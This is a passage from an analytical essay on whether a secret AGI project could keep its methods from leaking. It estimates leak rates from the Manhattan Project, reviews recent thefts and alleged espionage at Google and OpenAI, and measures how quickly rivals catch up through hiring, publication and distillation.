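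Critics soon found an error in Grimes's treatment of groups that shrink as members die or leave. In one example, a group of 5,000 conspirators halves every ten years. He calculated that the chance of exposure rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. A commenter on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), compared this to dead patients coming back to life in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) instead adds up the risk over time, which makes the chance in this example about 20% after 14 years, levelling off near 30%. The correction did not affect his results for groups of constant size, and it did not fix the mistake that Kloptdatwel had found.

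The data drew more serious objections. In the discussion that nmrqip started, the science writer Martin Robbins argued that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three cases when one rate was more than fifty times the others. The paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, adds that PRISM may have involved only hundreds or even tens of people, and that the sample has no small groups and no secrets that held. Leaving out secrets that held makes the leak rate look too high. Grimes concedes that his rate may be too high for this reason but thinks his inflated headcounts more than make up for it.

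The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes the fullest case against the headcounts in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He argues that the size of an agency has little to do with how many of its staff could discover a particular secret. Few NSA employees could have learned the full extent of its spying, whereas the Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals. Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers had been part of the conspiracy he exposed. In an AGI project, too, a systems administrator who comes across a secret could leak it as easily as the researcher who discovered it, so *N* should include everyone who can access the secret.

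### A leak rate from Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project can be used to estimate a rate of espionage. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) counts four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer. The Army opened its post there in April 1943, about 2.4 years before the war ended. The headcount is less certain, because the Army treated the town's population as highly classified and nobody attempted a census until April 1946. *Manhattan District History* (Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory, 1973) puts the population at 5,675 at the end of 1944, including families and construction workers. Over 2.4 years, that many people would make about 13,600 person-years, so four spies is a leak rate of about 3 per 10,000 person-years.

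At that rate, a project with 1,000 people would have an average of 1.5 spies over five years and about a 78% chance of having at least one. A project with 50 people that lasts two years would have about a 3% chance.

The true rate among people who worked at Los Alamos was probably higher. The US Department of Energy (DOE) reports that 42% of the workforce wore an Army uniform at the height of the war effort, and that the Army's technical unit there had over 1,800 men by September 1945. If nearly all the uniformed workers belonged to that unit, the workforce was about 4,300, which raises the rate to about 4 in 10,000. Accounting for the smaller workforce of 1943 and 1944 would raise it further. Wellerstein puts employment at Los Alamos at a couple of thousand at most, but his figures cover contractors' employees, so they probably exclude soldiers such as Greenglass and Seborer.

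Four cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if historians have found every spy, a long-run average anywhere from about one to ten could have produced four by chance. That puts the risk for the project with 1,000 people anywhere between 33% and 98%. Historians may also have missed some spies. Until 1995 the public knew only about Fuchs and Greenglass, so the same calculation would have given half the rate. Klehr and Haynes found evidence of Seborer's espionage in a few dozen easily overlooked pages among tens of thousands that the FBI had released.

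The choice of headcount makes an even larger difference. Six known spies worked in the American project, which employed 125,310 people at its peak. But the Joint Committee estimated that only a few hundred people had sweeping knowledge. The last row of the table assumes a headcount of 400 and counts only Fuchs and Hall as spies.

| Basis for the leak rate | Leak rate | Chance of a leak: 1,000 people, five years | Chance of a leak: 50 people, two years |
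|---|---|---|---|
| Public exposure of PRISM, with the headcount Grimes used | 4 in a million | 2% | 0.04% |
| Six spies in the whole Manhattan Project | 2 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Public exposure of the FBI laboratory, with the headcount Grimes used | 2.5 in 10,000 | 71% | 2% |
| Four spies in the population of Los Alamos | 3 in 10,000 | 78% | 3% |
| Two spies among 400 people with sweeping knowledge | 2 in 1,000 | Over 99% | 18% |

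A small team that knows all of an AGI project's key methods would most resemble the 400 people in the last row, so its risk over two years could be closer to 18% than to 3%.

### Why public exposure and espionage have different rates

The Los Alamos rate is about 75 times the lowest rate Grimes found. Much of that gap could come from his headcounts. If only 400 people knew about PRISM, his method gives about 3 in 10,000 for the NSA as well.

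But the two rates also measure different things. Los Alamos stayed secret from the American public until Hiroshima, even though at least four people there had helped the Soviet Union. Someone who goes public usually loses a career and may go to prison, while a spy hopes never to be caught. Foreign intelligence services also look for willing people and give them couriers and sometimes money. Wartime censorship made public exposure even less likely. A spy is a greater threat to a closed AGI project than a whistleblower who reveals only that it exists, so a rate based on public scandals is the wrong one for estimating the chance that its methods leak.

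The Los Alamos rate does not apply to every other program either. At that rate, the Soviet germ weapons program, which had about 40,000 workers, should have had about twelve leaks a year, yet it stayed hidden for about fifteen years. At the lowest of Grimes's rates, it would have had two or three leaks over the whole period, much closer to what is known to have happened. State control and compartmentalization help explain the difference.

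Espionage among Americans with access to secrets is normally much rarer than it was at Los Alamos. The Defense Personnel Security Research Center, a US government office, keeps a database of known cases, drawn largely from open sources. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008) covers 173 people from 1947 to 2007, or about three a year. Calculating a leak rate also requires the number of people with access to secrets, which changed a great deal over those sixty years. If three million Americans held security clearances at any one time, an illustrative figure, the rate would be about one in a million a year. That rate leaves out spies who were never caught, and most people with clearances know nothing that a foreign government would make a special effort to get. Los Alamos was one of the most valuable targets in the world, as a leading AGI project would be.

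### What the model leaves out

The model treats insiders as interchangeable, but recruiters look for the few who might agree to spy. Insiders also don't always act independently. Greenglass's relatives recruited him, and Klehr and Haynes describe the Seborers as part of a network of people connected to Soviet intelligence. If spies come in clusters, more projects will have no spies for the same average number per project, but the projects that do have spies will lose more secrets.

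The model also assumes that risk builds up steadily over time. Fuchs was already a spy when he reached Los Alamos, and Hall volunteered within his first year. If most spies arrive already willing to spy, the risk depends more on how many people the project hires than on how long they stay. At a rate of four spies per 5,675 people, a project that hires 1,000 people would have a risk of about 50%, even if it lasts only a year or two. High turnover would add to the risk, because every replacement is another chance to hire a spy.

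Compartmentalization reduces how much each leak reveals. Suppose a project divides 1,000 people into 20 separate teams of 50. At the Los Alamos rate, the chance that someone leaks something within five years is still 78%, but the chance that any particular team's secret leaks is only about 7%. Grimes dismisses compartmentalization for scientific conspiracies because outside scientists would check the results and discover the fraud. That argument does not apply to an AGI project, which would not show its results to outsiders.

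Hackers can steal secrets without an insider, and reducing the staff does little to stop them. If the 50-person project also faces an average of one successful break-in every ten years, its risk of a leak over two years rises from 3% to about 21%, nearly all of it from hacking.

Finally, the model counts every leak as a complete failure. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need only temporary and imperfect secrecy. Likewise, a leak defeats an AGI project only if it saves a rival more time than the project can spare. If a quarter of leaks did that, the risk for the project with 1,000 people would fall from 78% to about 31%. A leak near the end of the project would also do less harm, because the rival would have little time left to use it.

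### The case for small teams and short periods

Because leak rates are so uncertain, the model is more useful for comparing projects than for predicting whether a particular one will leak. The expected number of insider leaks is proportional to the number of people multiplied by the number of years. A project with 1,000 people that lasts five years has 5,000 person-years, while one with 50 people that lasts two years has 100. If both have the same leak rate, the expected number of leaks from the smaller project is one-fiftieth that of the larger, whatever the rate is.

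The small team may have a higher rate than the large project, because each member may know more and so be a better target. If the large project has the Los Alamos rate of 3 in 10,000 and the small team has the rate of 2 in 1,000 from the last row of the table, the small team is still much safer, with a risk of 18% against 78%. If the small team needed to keep its secret for only one year, the shortest period Yudkowsky thought safety work would take, its risk would be about 10%.

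## Thefts and attempted thefts at AI companies

The critics' third premise is that an AGI project would be no easier to guard than the secret programs of the past. Thefts and attempted thefts at companies trying to build AGI already provide some direct evidence on this. In the best-documented case, an engineer named Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files from Google and tried to use what he knew to build a company in China.

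### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers, where it trains and operates AI models. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential material to a personal cloud account on May 21, 2022, and continued until the following spring. The files described the company's own AI chips, its systems built around another supplier's chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case all concerned this infrastructure and did not include any trained models.

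Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They argued that 105 were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

Google restricted the most sensitive documents to employees whose duties related to them, but Ding's duties gave him access to information about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them. His job included writing software for chips Google bought from other companies, yet he could also read the internal specifications of the chips Google had designed itself. Under Groves's compartmentalization, he probably would not have been able to read those specifications.

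Google also logged file transfers, used software and human analysts to look for suspicious behavior, and automatically limited the network access of employees who traveled to China. Ding avoided immediate detection by copying the contents of files into new documents on his work laptop and uploading those instead.

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent nearly five months in China from October 2022 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

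MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains and funds startups, accepted Zhisuan into its program, and an affiliate agreed to invest for a 7% stake. In November 2023 Ding pitched the company at MiraclePlus's Demo Day. A few days later he sent colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

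Google first noticed something wrong when Ding uploaded more files from China on December 2. On December 8 he told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted all his confidential material, but did not mention the earlier uploads. Within weeks he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, downloaded the stolen files to his own computer and resigned.

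Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on three days in December to make it look as if he was at work in the United States.

The theft went unnoticed for about nineteen months, until almost eight months after the main series of uploads had ended. The evidence was in Google's records, so the investigator who questioned Ding on December 8 could probably have found it then. Ding gave himself away by appearing in public to raise money, which a spy for a foreign government would have had no reason to do.

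Google's opsec fell short of Yudkowsky's "adequate" grade, at least for these documents, because Ding stole them unnoticed using only his work laptop. Google may have guarded its models better than its engineering documents, but the case provides no evidence about that.

### The verdict and its partial reversal

On January 29, 2026, after an eleven-day trial, a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The defense lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, shared or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

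To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. So even the original verdict was not a finding that China had directed Ding.

The evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese state came mostly from the fall of 2023. His presentation to investors cited national policies on AI, and he applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, promising to help China match international levels of computing power. A Zhisuan memo from December named government agencies and universities as possible customers. But Ding had finished the main uploads by early May. Courthouse News reported that at a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria said it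 was "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intent in the spring from what he did in November.

Prosecutors answered that he could have had the plan as early as May 2022. They also pointed to December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer and was clearly courting state bodies. Chhabria doubted that they had ever presented that download to the jury as a separate theft.

On June 29 the judge refused Ding an acquittal or a new trial but put off deciding whether the government had proved intent to benefit China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he threw out all seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for theft, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes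 him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year in prison minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years for each count of theft. By comparison, Fuchs was sentenced to fourteen years in 1950. According to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000.

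The State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities on October 19. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two funds that MiraclePlus manages, and a company that one of them owns. China's commerce ministry objected the next day and said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. In the criminal case, the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

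The case is strong evidence that one employee could steal from a leading AI company for a long time, but it does not show that a state was behind him. In the Justice Department's first announcement of his arrest, the US attorney described him as working to enrich himself and two companies. A thief who starts out alone can still end up helping a state. A. Q. Khan seems to have started that way, but Pakistan later made full use of what he had copied.

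No public evidence shows that Ding's theft saved a rival any time. Zhisuan was a startup looking for money, and a company copying Google's supercomputers also needs thousands of advanced chips, which US export restrictions make hard for Chinese companies to buy. If getting the chips is the slowest step, stolen documents about how to connect them save little time. The documents might be more useful to a large Chinese company that already has the chips or can design its own.

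### The recording device at OpenAI

The most recent case is still before the courts, and this account comes largely from prosecutors. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. The company concluded that it had been there since about September 28. People who met in the room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government.

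Authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on October 9. He had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, and Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* says he was on the product team. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets, and he is presumed innocent.

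The complaint alleges that cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the other allegations. Alfozan had searched for information about OpenAI's meeting rooms and calendars. On October 5, after the company had found the recorder, he entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day he left a bag in another room, where security staff opened it and found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia.

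Prosecutors have also alleged that Alfozan has links to the Saudi state. They said he was in frequent contact with a member of the royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that the Saudi consulate offered to help with his bail. On October 19, a judge ordered him held, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

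The same judge decided on November 24 that Alfozan could leave jail on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) relays CNBC's report of the hearing. In their motion, his lawyers wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or was an unregistered Saudi agent. The prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over. A job offer from a foreign royal is some reason for suspicion, but a country might also ordinarily recruit an engineer this way.

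OpenAI found this recorder within about two days, far faster than Google found Ding's uploads. That is encouraging, but a recorder behind a television is easier to detect than copied files, because anyone might come across it and copying leaves nothing missing. The two-day figure also excludes the alleged Dropbox uploads, which may have gone on for longer.

If the allegations are true, the targets were conversations, which file monitoring does not protect. A single remark can matter a great deal, as Fuchs's warning about reactor plutonium did. An eavesdropper could learn something comparably important from one sentence between executives about which research approach has worked.

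### A hacked forum, a lawsuit and a leaked model

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. According to the New York Times, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the theft only when the Times revealed it in July 2024, more than a year after the company knew.

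Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files the month before, after accepting a job at OpenAI. A federal judge issued a temporary restraining order against him in September. If the allegations are accurate, xAI noticed the copying within weeks.

Meta lost control of model weights in 2023 without a break-in. In February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta had shared the files too widely to expect them to stay private, and it released the next version openly that July. The French company Mistral had a similar experience in January 2024, when a customer's employee leaked a version of an older model that Mistral had given the customer to try. In both cases people outside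 the company leaked the weights, much as Khan and Fuchs got their secrets through partner organizations.

### Whether anyone has stolen a closed model

The most damaging theft would be of model weights that a developer keeps private. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed case of such a theft as of December 2025. The two big criminal cases of 2026 concern other material. Ding took documents about infrastructure, and the charge against Alfozan concerns recorded speech.

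How reassuring this is depends on who the thief might be. A hobbyist or activist who stole a leading model would probably publish it, as happened with LLaMA, so the theft would be known within days. Criminals might try to sell it or demand a ransom, which would also be hard to keep quiet. The lack of any such episode is good evidence that none of these groups has stolen a leading model.

A foreign intelligence service would have every reason to keep quiet, and the history of atomic espionage shows how long it might manage to. Of the six main Soviet sources inside the American bomb project, the authorities identified only Hiskey within about three years. Suppose that a state copied a leading model three years ago, and that the theft had the same five-in-six chance of staying hidden. Someone who had thought such a theft 50% likely, and who has heard nothing since, should still think it about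 45% likely:

(0.5 × 5/6) ÷ (0.5 × 5/6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.45.

Six spies are a small sample, and the 50% is only an example. But the calculation shows that if thefts usually take many years to come to light, a lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. Thefts might come to light faster at an AI company, because a large model's weights fill a very large file and computers record transfers. But Google's records contained the evidence against Ding for nineteen months before anyone looked. A company that did discover a theft might also say nothing, as OpenAI did in 2023.

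Nothing in the public record supports Andreessen's assumption that China was getting nightly downloads from every American lab, but these cases cannot rule it out. They show that an insider could copy a great deal without a sophisticated operation, so the assumption is not absurd.

### How the AI cases compare with the atomic spies

| Case | What the thief took or sought | Apparent motive | How long before the company noticed |
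|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Designs for chips and supercomputers | Money and a career in China | About nineteen months |
| Intrusion at OpenAI | Employees' discussions of technology | Unknown | A few months at most |
| Recording device at OpenAI (alleged) | Executives' conversations | Unknown | About two days |
| Li at xAI (alleged) | Confidential files | Possibly a new job at a rival | Weeks |
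| LLaMA leak at Meta | Model weights | Apparently to share them | The leak was public from the start |

Most of the atomic spies acted out of belief, but the clearest motive in the AI cases is personal advancement. A thief with that motive is easier to catch, because profiting from stolen knowledge usually requires advertising it to investors or a new employer. Hall, by contrast, had to tell only his Soviet contacts what he had done.

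AI companies may also have ideological thieves. Many people in the field believe that AGI could decide the future of the world, and some think no single company or country should control it. Hall gave a similar reason for helping the Soviet Union. An employee who secretly gave a model to another country for the sake of a balance of power would be far harder to find than Ding, so the known cases may mislead us about thieves' motives.

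Vetting failed in different ways. The Army and the British hired Fuchs and Hiskey despite warnings. The indictment describes Google's precautions at length, including guards, badges, training and confidentiality agreements, but mentions no background investigation like the one for a government clearance. Such an investigation would probably have found nothing against Ding in 2019, three years before he took the first file. Repeating it every few years might have revealed his job at Rongshu. Screeners who asked Alfozan about foreign contacts might have learned of the royal family member, if the alleged contact had begun by the time OpenAI hired him.

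Ding also fits the leak-rate model better than Fuchs, who was already a spy when he arrived. Ding began stealing after three years on the job, and the risk that an employee will do this grows the longer a project lasts.

AI companies seem to detect thefts much sooner than the bomb project did, in days or months instead of years. Part of the difference is probably real, since Google's logs showed what Ding had uploaded once the company checked them, whereas MI5 and the FBI had to rely on old cables and confessions. But part of it arises because the AI cases are recent. A theft that began in 2023 and takes seven years to discover, as Fuchs's did, will not be known until 2030. Similarly, a list of known atomic spies made in 1946 would have included Hiskey and Nunn May but left out Fuchs and Hall.

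## How AI know-how spreads without theft

An AI company could prevent all theft and still lose its lead within months, because rivals have other ways to catch up, many of them legal. They can hire its staff, read its papers or rediscover its methods. If the company sells access to its model, they can also train their own models on its answers.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asks how far such methods can take companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. In 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined.

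### Staff who change employers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, which since 1872 has refused to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still forbids departing engineers to take files or use particular secrets, but they may use their general skill and experience in a new job. If a researcher steers a new team away from an approach that failed at the old company, the old company will rarely find out, let alone prove it. Courts in some other states can block a move on the grounds that the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets, but California's courts have rejected that argument.

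In one way, a new hire is more useful to a rival than a spy's documents, because the hire brings tacit knowledge and can answer questions for years. But one person rarely knows everything that goes into a leading model, so the rival may need to hire several.

Researchers also take know-how to the leading companies. Ho points out that some have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, but many others have moved from poorer institutions to richer ones, especially from universities to companies. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. This suggests that job changes erode a company's lead over its American competitors more than over its Chinese ones. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example.

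### Publication

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Leading companies have since become much more secretive about their best methods, but a rival can work out much of a method from an outline. In late 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and gave only a general description of how it worked. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. According to Ho, it scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold's 90%. DeepMind published its full method on the same day the academics published theirs, so keeping the details secret had given it a seven-month lead over a less accurate system.

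### Reasoning models after o1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial, error and reward, and that the model did better when it reasoned for longer. OpenAI did not publish the method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Other companies still had their own reasoning models within a few months.

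| Model | Release | Days after o1-preview | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 69 | The model's reasoning, but no method |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | November 28, 2024 | 77 | The weights, but no training method |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 98 | The model's reasoning, but no method |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 130 | The weights and a paper on the method |
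| Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | January 20, 2025 | 130 | A paper on the method, but no weights |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 165 | The model's reasoning, but no method |

DeepSeek's paper explained how to train a language model to reason, which OpenAI had kept to itself. DeepSeek took a model it had already trained, gave it math and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for getting them right. The model learned to write longer chains of reasoning without anyone showing it how. An early version's score on a competition math exam rose from 16% to 71% during this training. The paper also described two approaches that had failed, which spared its readers some wasted effort.

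OpenAI had shown the followers that the approach worked and named its main ingredient, a hint much like the one Stalin got from Hiroshima. The followers also had much of the groundwork already. In February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. The case is closer to two groups building on the same public research than to one copying the other.

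Release dates probably understate OpenAI's lead, since it had o1 working for some time before announcing it. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI system called Q*, which could solve simple math problems. If Q* was an early version of the same method, OpenAI was about a year ahead of DeepSeek's first preview, and most of that year passed before OpenAI released o1. After the release, the best-equipped rivals may have needed only days to work out the method. Ho has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced it within about two weeks of the announcement.

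### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and discards the bad ones, such as code that fails when run. It then trains its own model to produce the remaining answers. If the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, the new model can learn ways of solving problems that it might otherwise have needed much trial and error to find. In the original version of the technique, the weaker model also learns from the probability the stronger model assigned to each possible next word, but outsiders usually see only the finished text.

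A company loses part of the advantage its secrets gave it when outsiders distill its model, even though they do not get the model's weights or code or learn how the company trained it.

In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) noted that major AI companies routinely distill their own best models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges and moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

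The NSA, CISA and FBI took up the accusation on September 8, 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of their activities. It alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It also alleged that they had got around regional restrictions through intermediaries called "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies called distillation "the critical core" of the companies' AI work.

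The published replies came mainly from the Chinese government. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry calling the accusations groundless and distillation a common practice that American companies also use on Chinese models. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a note from a Georgetown University research center, the ministry had answered an earlier accusation against Moonshot by denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries do it. CNN asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment, but its story, in Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026), includes no answer from either. A year earlier, when *Nature* published its R1 paper, DeepSeek had said that it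 did not deliberately train R1's underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that some web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models.

The ministry is right that borrowing goes both ways. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. But Moonshot had released K2.5 for anyone to download, while the American companies forbid what the agencies describe.

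The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and its V3 model, but at least eight of them came out after R1, so DeepSeek could have used those only for later versions. The list also omits o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, so it provides little evidence that DeepSeek got its reasoning method by distilling that model.

The agencies make a more specific accusation against Moonshot, that it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on July 16, 2026. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives figures that put Claude Fable 5's release around June 9. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected the data, trained on it and released Kimi K3 within about five weeks. That would have been enough time for the last stages of training but little more.

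### How much ability distillation transfers

The agencies say distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper but give no figures. Ho tries to estimate the effect and warns that the evidence is patchy. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, on about 800,000 examples from R1. A version with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) scored 73% on a competition math exam, close to R1's 80%, and 62% on a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 72%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 29% and 34%.

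Distillation saved an enormous amount of computing power for math but much less for science. Ho concludes that across a broad range of abilities, it might let a company use several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It also doesn't take much data, since the R1 examples came to about 4 billion tokens and MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude.

Distilled models also tend to do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other work. A developer that wants strong reasoning on many kinds of tasks still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires computing power and skilled engineers.

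### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, give a rough idea of how long a closed company's abilities stay exclusive. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) takes the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and counts back to the last time the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with. Epoch AI's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

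Raschka measures how many days each open-weight model lags behind the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates use narrower tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports on hacking ability, as does Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), which uses measurements by a British government institute. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones, which developers cannot practice on.

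| Estimate | What it measures | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| British institute, in Semafor, August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
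| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests are probably the best guide to real ability, so the true gap may be closer to eight months than three. All the estimates are shorter than the one year that Yudkowsky thought safety work would take at a minimum, and well short of the two-year lead he wanted. They already include the help that followers got from job changes, papers and distillation, so reducing them further for these would count the same help twice.

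The comparison is somewhat unfair to closed projects, because these companies sell their models, which Yudkowsky's project would not do, and they may have better ones that they have not released. But a company's nearest rival is usually another closed company. Between February 5 and March 5, 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a model, and the three scored within 1.4 points of one another on Epoch's index. Edwards and Emberson equate 8 points with about four months, so the gap is about three weeks, well within the margin of error. A project with rivals this close would have almost no lead to protect.

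### Computing power as the slow step

For a company short of chips, getting enough of them is often the slowest step, as making plutonium was for the Soviet bomb. Suppose a rival needs twelve months to gather the chips for a training run and eight months to work out the method, and does both at once. A leak that cuts the eight months to one saves no time overall. But if the leaked idea also lets the rival train the same model with a third of the chips, and it acquires chips at a steady rate, it will have enough after four months, so the leak saves it eight months.

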